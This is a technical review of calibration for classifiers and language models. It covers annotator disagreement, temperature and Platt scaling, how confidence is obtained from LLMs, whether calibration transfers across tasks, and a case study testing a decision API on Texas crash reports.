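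In one pair, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper preprints at perhaps as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second gives $5 as a possible price. The annotators had used all three labels for this pair, but only "neither" passed the check. Of the 500 pairs, 188 (38%) had at least one label that failed. Even so, the average number of different labels per pair only fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which means much of the disagreement was genuine. The 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI came from other people, but they probably contain mistakes too, so a model that matched those votes perfectly would probably reproduce some of the mistakes.

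A 60/40 split can also occur when everyone agrees. All 100 employees might think the refund message is both a complaint and a question, but the form allows only one answer, and 60 happen to pick "complaint". In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend letting people mark every label that reasonably applies, or adding an option such as "Maybe" to a yes/no question. They compared five commercial language models as judges of whether texts were toxic. The model the usual method picked as best performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for cases where more than one label reasonably applies.

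### Fitting a temperature to the votes

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much the choice of target matters when recalibrating a model. The test used ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 people's labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature on majority labels from a validation set and another on the vote shares of half the test items. Dogah then compared both sets of probabilities with the vote shares of the other half, using the Brier score summed over all options.

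Dogah tested three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of the two parts of ChaosNLI, for nine configurations in total. In all nine, the temperature fitted to majority labels scored worse than the one fitted to vote shares. The gap averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language, and ranged from 0.002 to 0.134 overall. The temperature fitted to vote shares was always higher, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and between 2.2 and 3.5 for language. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, also did worse in all nine when Dogah fitted it to majority labels.

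The difference between images and language comes partly from how the items were chosen. CIFAR-10H covers a whole test set, while ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed.

Dogah's other results suggest that something besides the labels contributed to the language gap. If the labels were the only cause, the temperature fitted on majority labels should have had a lower ECE on those labels than the other temperature. Its ECE was higher in five of the six language configurations, and in the most extreme case it was 0.241 compared with 0.041. The validation items were probably easier than the test items, so distribution shift would explain some of the gap.

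The models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters. On one part of ChaosNLI, all three language models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, which Dogah considers near chance (guessing among three options would give 33%). The gap shrank as model size increased on that part but grew elsewhere, so the study doesn't show whether larger models have a larger gap.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why majority labels lead to a temperature that is too low. Suppose a model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.8 on messages that 60% of annotators label as complaints. Majority labels make all these answers right, so fitting to them pushes the probability towards 1, whereas fitting to the vote shares pushes it towards 0.6. A single temperature is fitted to all the messages, so each contested message with a majority label pulls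 it down.

They demonstrated this on simulated data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of cases. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, so a tester who had only majority labels would have reported an improvement. But the ECE measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

Tao and colleagues then fitted temperatures to real votes in two ways, using either the full vote shares or the label of one randomly chosen annotator per item. These are the ECEs, in percent, measured on randomly drawn labels:

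| Data and model | Fitted on majority labels | Fitted on vote shares | Fitted on one random label per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10H, Vision Transformer | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 |

All the temperatures for a model come from the same items, so this is a cleaner comparison than Dogah's. Fitting on vote shares improved the Brier score by 0.017 and 0.020 on ChaosNLI, about a quarter of Dogah's average improvement for language. On CIFAR-10H it improved the score by 0.002 and 0.004, similar to Dogah's result. The two studies used different models, but Dogah's figure for language probably overstates the effect of the labels alone.

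One label per message, from a randomly chosen person, is enough to test calibration. Across many messages that 60% of people would label "complaint", about 60% of these single labels will be "complaint". Taking a majority vote discards this information. A firm whose employees each label different messages may therefore already have suitable data, if it assigns the messages at random.

A more flexible correction didn't make up for fitting to the wrong target. When Tao and colleagues fitted one to majority labels, it had a higher error than a single temperature in seven of eight tests. For users who have only majority labels, they propose moving some probability from the majority label to the others before fitting, with the amount based on the model's average confidence. This cut the error by 9% to 77%, but it works well only if that confidence is a good guide to how much people disagree.

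### Which messages, and whose votes?

A temperature changes how confident a model is overall, but it can't tell the model which messages people will dispute. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram that five people had graded for severity. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of them. The researchers corrected a classifier in several ways and compared its probabilities with the vote shares:

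| Version of the classifier | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, uncorrected | 0.294 |
| Temperature fitted on majority labels | 0.182 |
| More flexible correction fitted on majority labels | 0.164 |
| Flexible correction fitted on vote shares | 0.144 |
| Retrained on vote shares, then corrected | 0.137 |

Five votes are a small sample, so even a model that predicted the true annotator distribution exactly would score about 0.069. Most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence, and majority labels were enough to do that. On two other datasets, a flexible correction fitted on vote shares was no better than a temperature fitted on majority labels.

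Even after correction, the model's confidence was a poor guide to which comments had divided the annotators, with a rank correlation of only 0.14. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. Asking a language model many times is a poor substitute for asking several people, because the spread of each model's answers correlated only weakly with the disagreement among people (between 0.20 and 0.24). A smaller model trained on the same kind of comments reached a correlation of 0.47.

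A probability of 0.6 can thus mean that people would disagree about the message, or that the message is clear to people but hard for the model to classify. Sending the message to an employee resolves the doubt in the second case but only adds one more opinion in the first.

Vote shares also depend on who votes. Bisharat and colleagues also used EPIC, a dataset of texts that men and women labelled as ironic or not. Both groups found irony about equally often (32% and 30% of the time), but their majorities differed on 26% of the texts. A model that returns one probability per text can't match both groups. Training on vote shares brought the model slightly closer to each group's votes but left the gap between the groups unchanged.

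### Scores on a scale

Two people rating the same text from 0 to 100 rarely choose the same number. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) therefore counted a model's score as right if it fell within a set distance of the human score, such as 10 points. They tested eight language models on 14 qualities, including politeness and hate speech. Each model also gave a probability that its score was close enough. The average gap between these probabilities and the share of scores that were close enough ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the models. GPT-5-mini's ranking of the texts was the closest to the human ranking, but its gap was 0.47.

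A tolerance allows for small differences between raters, but it is the same whether the raters agreed on a text or were far apart. The tester also has to choose the tolerance, and more answers count as right when it is wider.

Wang and colleagues show how bad confidences can distort research. They had GPT-5-nano judge whether sentences from US central bank minutes favoured tighter or looser policy, and estimated how the balance of these sentences changed with inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only sentences with a confidence above 90% was meant to remove bad labels, but it lowered the coefficient to 0.026, further from the human estimate. This is one case with 37 documents, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

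Recalibrating with Platt scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.03, but corrections like this tended to move all the confidences close to the base rate, which makes them useless for choosing which labels to keep. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the answers, but it left GPT-5-mini with an ECE of 0.26. The original confidences probably contained too little information for any correction to make them useful.

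### When a later fact settles the case

Votes are a poor target when something other than people's opinion determines the answer. A payment is fraudulent or legitimate whatever the reviewers think, and a biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Suppose 30% of dermatologists would call a type of lesion malignant from a photograph, but biopsies find cancer in only 10% of these lesions. A model that matches the votes returns 0.30, which is three times the actual risk, and asking more dermatologists would not correct the error.

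Tao and colleagues describe disagreement among dermatologists as irreducible and calibrate models to it on two collections of skin photographs. That disagreement is the right target for predicting what a randomly chosen dermatologist would say, but a patient wants to know whether the lesion is cancerous. The votes in these experiments were simulated, and they depended only on the condition, not on how hard each photograph was to judge.

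When the facts are available, the ordinary definition of calibration applies and no votes are needed, though disagreement among experts can still help predict the outcome. But the facts often become known late, and only for some cases. A bank that investigates only suspicious payments, for example, doesn't learn how many of the others were fraudulent.

Majority votes are the right target when a vote really does decide the matter. If three employees vote on each message and the firm acts on the result, the model should predict the panel's verdict. For a message that 60% of employees would call a complaint, a panel of three chooses "complaint" with probability

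0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The probability is 0.68 with five employees and about 0.98 with 101, so even here, a confidence near 1 is right only if the panel is very large.

### Choosing the target

To choose a target, a firm can ask what would show that a label was wrong:

| What would show that a label was wrong | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Fraud, cancer | The outcome of each case |
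| A written rule | Routing messages to teams | Labels from someone who applies the rule correctly |
| A panel's vote | Appeals against the removal of a post | The verdict of a panel of that size |
| Only other people's judgement | Tone, offensiveness | The annotator distribution of the people whose judgement matters |

If a firm isn't sure whether its annotators are all trying to find the same answer, it can have them judge each other's labels. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model for these judgments in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. If approval depends mostly on the item, some items are hard and one shared answer is a reasonable assumption. If it depends mostly on who gave the label and who is judging it, the annotators probably interpret the task differently, and treating one label as correct would hide that.

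Data from the *VariErr NLI* study show that this also depends on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When they counted a label as wrong if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but the same data fit either view of the task, depending on the definition.

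The refund message could belong in more than one row of the table, depending on what the firm needs the label for. If the firm must answer every complaint within a fixed number of days, it needs a written definition of a complaint, and employees whose labels don't match that definition have made a mistake. If it wants to know what share of its staff would read the message as a complaint, 0.60 is the right answer.

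## Does a language model's calibration carry over from one kind of task to another?

People use the same language model to answer exam questions, grade essays and route support messages. A developer can easily test its calibration on exam questions, but a firm using it to route messages wants to rely on its probabilities for that task. Unlike an image classifier, which returns probabilities directly, a language model writes text, so a tester has to choose how to get a probability from it. This choice affects the test result.

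### Getting a probability from a model that writes text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options labelled A to D, the tester can read the probabilities of those four tokens and rescale them to sum to 1. With longer labels, the tester may need the probabilities of every token in each label, because two labels can begin with the same token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of "card_arrived" and "card_declined".

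The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If seven of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 0.7. For open questions, answers that mean the same thing count as the same.

Language models tend to state their confidence in coarse numbers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that most of these numbers lay between 80% and 100%, often at multiples of 5, and that accuracy was much lower than the models' stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) still found coarse values. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, classified sentences from film reviews,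 it used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. The same pattern appeared on four datasets and with a second model.

A firm that wants to check the least confident 20% of answers by hand can't select them if more than half of the answers have the same confidence value. The coarse values also make it hard to compare methods. Testers often plot how accuracy rises as they reject more of the least confident answers, and use the area under this curve as a score. With eight values, the curve has only a few points, which the tester can join with straight lines or steps. Merdjanovska and colleagues, who recommend steps, found that this choice alone could move the repeated-answers method from first place to last.

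They also found a remedy that takes little compute, which is to average the numbers the model might write, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model would write "95" with probability 0.6 and "80" with probability 0.4, its confidence is 89% instead of whichever number it writes. This scored best of the methods they compared, 2.3 points above plain stated numbers.

The three methods can disagree widely about the same model. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compared them on a smaller Qwen3 model that they had trained further on mathematics. They included a variant called P(True), in which the model reads its own answer and the tester takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. These are the average ECEs on five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions:

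| Source of the confidence | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.339 | 0.612 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.172 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.343 | 0.531 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 |

All four methods did much worse on factual questions. The model answered correctly about 60% of the time on mathematics and 31% of the time on facts, but its average stated confidence fell only from 97% to 91%. Agreement worked best on both kinds of question, but it took almost nine times as long as a single answer.

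Agreement also did well in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, were remarkably well calibrated by this measure on open-ended questions. A claim that a language model is calibrated therefore means little without the method used to get its probabilities. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that stated numbers and token probabilities both depend on how the tester asks for them, and provides a checklist of what to report, including which answer the tester scored and what else was in the prompt.

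### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

Much of the optimism about language models' calibration goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and on true/false questions.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced one of the answer options with "none of the above", which meant the model could no longer assume that one of the specific answers was right. A firm makes a similar change when it adds "other" to its list of teams.

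Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know the answer to a question. The models did this well on the kind of question they had trained on. After training on trivia, they could also tell to some extent which questions they could answer in story completion, mathematics and code, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. Mainly the ranking of the questions carried over, and a firm can't use a ranking alone to estimate how many of its messages will go to the wrong team.

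### Hard questions and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time, and underconfident on science questions and on reading questions from a college admission test, where they did well.

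These sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This is a known-chance problem, because official US life tables give the right probability for any guess. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year of the truth was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

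The models' confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy did. The same model can therefore be underconfident on an easy exam and overconfident on a firm's messages. A correction fitted on the exam would make its calibration on the messages worse, as happened with the image classifier EVA on badly damaged photographs.

The effect varied widely between models. For the five models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, and stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability. For the other six, the figures were 0.150 and 0.48. One of these, Claude Haiku 3, was about 80% confident on average, and its confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder. Reasoning models are now standard, so the problem has probably become smaller on questions like these, where the difficulty is clear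 from the prompt. It is harder to tell from a support message how often the model will get it wrong.

Newer tests suggest that good calibration on one kind of task still doesn't guarantee it on another. *BAS* (2026), which scores confidence by how well it supports decisions, found that the strongest models had an ECE close to zero on multiple-choice medical questions but were severely overconfident on harder tasks, especially when they lacked a specific fact.

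Difficulty also complicates comparisons between models, because the same test is easier for a more accurate model. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration rankings can change when the comparison controls for accuracy. A firm that picks the best-calibrated model on a leaderboard may just be picking the one whose accuracy happens to suit the test.

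### Training that rewards only right answers

Developers often train reasoning models with a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and there is no extra penalty for being certain of a wrong one.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this with ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to produce the right label directly. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples of common-sense questions, and separately on 500 examples of content moderation, where the model decides whether a prompt is safe or unsafe. They then tested each version on the same dataset and on another of the same kind. Averaged over the three sizes, the ECEs of the answer token were:

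| Test data | Before training | Supervised training | Rewards for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| XSTest, a second moderation set (new) | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

With the rewards, the models' accuracy rose while nearly all their confidences stayed close to 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank a little and calibration didn't get worse. But a reader can't use confidences that are all close to 1 to decide which answers to check.

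Yaldiz and colleagues found that once a model has reasoned in writing, the probability of its answer token is a poor measure of its uncertainty. Before any training, at least 94% of the models' sampled answers had a token probability above 0.99. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer, taken from a different question, the models switched their answers in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new answer token also had a probability near 1. The token's probability depends on the conclusion of the reasoning, and hardly at all on whether that conclusion is right. The supervised models answered without reasoning first, which may explain part of their advantage.

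Supervised training can also worsen calibration if it goes on too long. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a Llama 3 model during fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, along with two image classifiers. In all three, calibration error reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

### Rewarding honest confidence

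A developer can also put calibration into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also does best by choosing the most likely answer.

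The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero. Replacing the Brier penalty with a log penalty would cause the same problem, even with the reward for right answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the reward for a right answer.

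The proof covers only the training questions. To see what happens on other tasks, Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked something it needed. This makes the training more like a support inbox than most exams are. They then tested it on six other sets of questions on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

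| Training | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers, with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the model trained on HotpotQA, the calibration reward halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. But that error was still seven times the 0.03 measured on HotpotQA, so a developer who published only the HotpotQA figure would mislead users about the model's calibration on other tasks. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, its ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on five other datasets. On unfamiliar questions the model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its confidences in different answers to one question could add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues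 acknowledge that calibration error often remains high outside the training tasks.

### Do some tasks go together?

Training a model to state calibrated confidence might carry over to some kinds of task and not to others. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports two families of task: those where the model has to reason its way to an answer, and those where it has to find the answer in a text and copy it. Training on some tasks in a family helped on other tasks in the same family, but training on one family made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

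The paper's explanation is that a single number mixes doubt about whether the reasoning is sound with doubt about whether the model has found the right passage. When the model learned to express these separately, supervised training was enough to make confidence carry over between the task families. It isn't clear which family routing a support message would belong to, since it takes little reasoning and there is no passage to copy.

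Ni and colleagues got a better result between mathematics and factual questions by leaving the language model alone. They trained a small separate network, the companion, which reads the language model's internal activations as it writes an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. Its training data were the answers that the model had given while it learned from about 40,000 mathematics problems, including its early mistakes. They compared the companion with a network of the same design that had learned only from the finished model's answers, and with a model that they had trained using Damani and colleagues' reward:

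| Method, trained on mathematics | ECE on mathematics | ECE on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward | 0.105 | 0.354 |
| Separate network, finished model's answers only | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| Companion, answers from throughout training | 0.103 | 0.104 |

The three methods did about equally well on mathematics, so a test on mathematics would not have shown which of them would still work on facts. The companion's error stayed the same even though the language model's accuracy halved. The companion also did more than lower every confidence by the same amount. On factual questions, a version of it gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

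This is the best evidence so far that calibration can carry over between quite different subjects. It may not contradict the finding about task families, because that study changed the model's reports about itself, while the companion only uses signals already present in the model. Those signals may be much the same in mathematics and trivia. But the companion needs the model's activations, which commercial services don't usually provide to firms.

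### Can a correction move from one task to another?

A user usually can't retrain a model or see inside it, but can recalibrate its outputs. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They studied language models as judges, which read another model's answer and return the probability that it is correct. There were 40 answers from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, general knowledge, summaries and computer code.

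For each of eight small judges, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from one domain and applied it to 24 from another, which gave 448 transfers. They also tried fitting the correction on 16 answers from the new domain itself. These are the average Brier scores, with the share of transfers in which the correction made the score worse:

| Correction | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
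| Platt scaling from another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature from another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature from all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 answers in the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Temperature scaling carried over much better than Platt scaling. The judges were badly overconfident almost everywhere, so making their probabilities less extreme helped in most domains. Platt scaling also learns how often answers are right in the domain it is fitted on. In a fifth of the fits, it returned nearly the same probability for every answer, whatever the judge's probability was, and that number is wrong in any domain where the accuracy is different.

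A program that returns 0.5 for every answer has a Brier score of exactly 0.25. With a temperature taken from a single other domain, the judges scored worse than that, and even with labels from the new domain they scored only slightly better. The correction mostly removed false confidence, and the corrected probabilities were little help in deciding which answers to accept.

Platt scaling from another domain was riskier for stronger judges. With four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the score worse in 55% of the transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the score from 0.232 to 0.284 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new domain improved the score to 0.180 and never made it worse. That is only one strong judge, but the result makes sense, because a model that starts with better probabilities has less error for a correction from another domain to remove.

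Afrin and Shihab found that similar accuracy in two domains, meaning that the judge's answers are right about equally often in both, is a weak guide to whether a correction will carry over. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They also give an example in which this guide fails completely. A judge returns 0.25 for half the answers and 0.75 for the rest. In one domain these probabilities are right, but in the other, 75% of the answers given 0.25 are correct and only 25% of those given 0.75 are. Half of the answers are correct in both domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

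Improving the probabilities didn't always improve decisions. Afrin and Shihab used a rule that accepts an answer if its probability is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains. Abstaining carries half the penalty of a mistake. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains together pushed many probabilities below the threshold. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

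### A calibrator for any classification task

Dhar and colleagues tried to build one correction for every model and task. It uses labelled examples that the user puts in the prompt. The language model processes these examples in order, so its prediction for each one can be compared with the label that follows. Their calibrator, a very small network, takes as input these predictions, the model's confidence in each, and whether each was right. It then estimates the probability that the model's next answer is correct.

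The calibrator doesn't receive the text itself, which helps it on new tasks. When the researchers added information about the content, the average ECE on those tasks rose from 0.054 to 0.085, because the calibrator had learned about its training tasks instead of how to use the record.

They trained it on three language models and ten tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. These are the average ECEs for three of the models on five of the tasks, with examples chosen at random:

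| Task | No correction | Temperature fitted on the examples | Universal calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.189 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.164 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 0.164 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Toxic comments | 0.152 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| Harmful prompts | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.075 |

For the fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average ECE on four tasks fell from 0.122 to 0.045 with only five to eight examples in the prompt. When a model was already well calibrated, the calibrator occasionally made its calibration slightly worse. On one set of product reviews, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.049 to 0.054.

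This is encouraging for a firm that wants to route messages, because sorting requests to a voice assistant is a similar task. But the method that carries over learns from labels, which the firm still has to supply. A temperature fitted on the same examples achieved more than four fifths of the average improvement across the eight tasks. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab found that 16 labels from the right domain helped their judges more than corrections fitted on any other domain.

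### Answer keys and human labels

Most of these tests move from one task with an answer key to another. Ni and colleagues went from mathematics to factual questions, and Damani and colleagues from questions about paragraphs to trivia, science and arithmetic. In HotpotQA, an answer counted as right only if it matched the key word for word, a strict rule that leaves no room for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab covered the widest range of tasks, but they used no human labels. A program checked the numbers and ran the code. For summaries, it measured the overlap with a reference text, and a small model decided the borderline cases. People would disagree about summaries, but this test can't show how well a judge's probabilities reflect that disagreement.

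Two of the studies include tasks closer to those a firm would have. Yaldiz and colleagues tested content moderation, and Dhar and colleagues tested toxicity detection and the sorting of requests. People disagree about which comments are toxic, but both studies treat one label per text as correct, so they test calibration to a dataset's labels and not to the spread of opinion behind them. Dhar and colleagues also took the examples in the prompt from the same dataset as the test cases, so the calibrator could adjust to the standard that dataset's labellers applied.

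Yaldiz and colleagues' moderation models were less well calibrated on a new dataset. After supervised training, their ECE was 0.042 on the dataset they had trained on and 0.090 on the other one. The models trained on common-sense questions improved from 0.074 to 0.046 on a new set that was easier for them. There was only one pair of datasets for each task, so this difference may be chance, but we would also expect it if moderation datasets differ in what they label unsafe while sets of exam questions share the same standard of what is true. The gaps were much larger for the social science texts in the previous section, where the reference was people's own scores.

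## What have tests of decision models on real tasks found?

In Almeida's launch post, TypeSafe claims that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities, whatever the task. The post also explains "calibrated" as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which is a much weaker property than calibration. A model that is right 50% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8, and 60% of the time when it gives 0.9, has this property even though both probabilities are 30 points too high.

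### How the makers support their claims

Islam points out that the launch post compares Jev's probabilities with larger models' predictions rather than with outcomes. This comparison requires no labelling, but it can favour the wrong model.

Suppose a large model gives each of 1,000 messages a 0.9 probability of being a complaint, and 700 of them are complaints. A small model that also returns 0.9 agrees perfectly with the large one but is overconfident by 20 points, while a small model that returns 0.7 is calibrated but agrees less closely. Even when the large model is calibrated, disagreement with it doesn't prove an error. If the large model correctly gives 0.9 to half of the messages and 0.5 to the rest, a small model that returns 0.7 for all of them differs from it by 20 points on every message but is still calibrated.

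Rafe and Das (2026) report in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that TypeSafe has published no calibration metrics, though it says it optimised the probabilities against outcomes during training.

OpenAI describes its product more modestly. Its *Decisions* guide introduces the API only by the three types of question it handles. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news report based on the company's announcement, describes the yes/no answer as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. This explains what the number is meant to measure but not how accurate it is, since an estimate can be badly calibrated.

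Customers rely on the confidence scores anyway. The same report quotes a manager at Box, a document storage company that uses the API to route business documents and sends the less confident cases to reviewers. On 30 insurance certificates, the API was as accurate as OpenAI's slower general-purpose service. That comparison provides little evidence about whether the confidence scores are reliable. If the API got 27 of the 30 right, for example, Box would have only three mistakes for checking whether wrong answers had lower confidence.

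### Police crash reports

Texas police officers fill in a form and write a short account of each crash. The accounts often mention things the form leaves out, such as a driver falling asleep, but officers write more than half a million of them a year. Rafe and Das used Jev to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, which cost about $30. The calibration results cover the 16 yes/no questions.

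Three people with graduate training in transport safety read and labeled 400 of the accounts. They were given the same written criteria as Jev and labeled what the officer had written, not what had probably happened. This produced 2,416 usable labels. Most of the events are rare, so a random sample would have contained few cases in the middle of Jev's range. Rafe and Das therefore chose accounts that covered the whole range and weighted the results to represent all the accounts.

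This task is better defined than most. The coders agreed on 99.0% of their labels and took a median of 7.4 seconds on each. Rafe and Das dropped the 49 cases that the coders found unclear or couldn't agree on. A support inbox with vaguer categories would probably be harder.

Even so, Jev's probabilities were not calibrated. They averaged 4.8%, while the true share of "yes" answers was 2.7%. This difference accounted for nearly all of the calibration error of 0.0231. An office that added up the probabilities to count events would overcount by about 80%.

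The calibration error of 0.023 is smaller than most of those in earlier sections because the events are rare. A program that returned 0.05 for every question would have the same calibration error. The Brier score distinguishes Jev from such a program. Jev's score was 0.0045, 83% better than always stating the base rate.

The calibration slope was 1.63, which means that the probabilities were not extreme enough. Islam summarises this as underconfidence, but the intercept of −0.82 matters as much as the slope. Together they give this curve:

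| Jev's probability of "yes" | Share of "yes" on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |

Jev's probabilities were too high below about 0.79 and too low above it, which is why Rafe and Das describe the main problem as a shift in level. The curve is least certain in the middle, because Jev gave fewer than 3% of the accounts a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 on any one question.

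Recalibration reduced the error from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling on half of the labelled accounts and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 50 random splits. A more flexible correction did equally well. They also fitted a separate correction for each of the 11 questions that had at least 20 "yes" labels. This reduced the error on ten of them and slightly increased it on a question about vehicle defects. At their median pace, the coders needed only about 3.4 hours each to produce the labels.

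### A floor under rare events

Rafe and Das found that Jev rounds its yes/no probabilities to two decimals. In 2.4 million answers, the lowest probability it returned was 0.01, and it returned 1 only twice.

This makes calibration impossible for rare events. If every probability is at least 0.01, so is the average. A calibrated model's average probability equals the base rate ρ, so when ρ is below 0.01 the model can't be calibrated, and

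ECE ≥ 0.01 − ρ

For example, officers record phone use on the form in 0.43% of crashes. The calibration error for phone use, measured against the form, is therefore at least 0.0057, however well Jev ranks the accounts. The same limit applies to three other questions.

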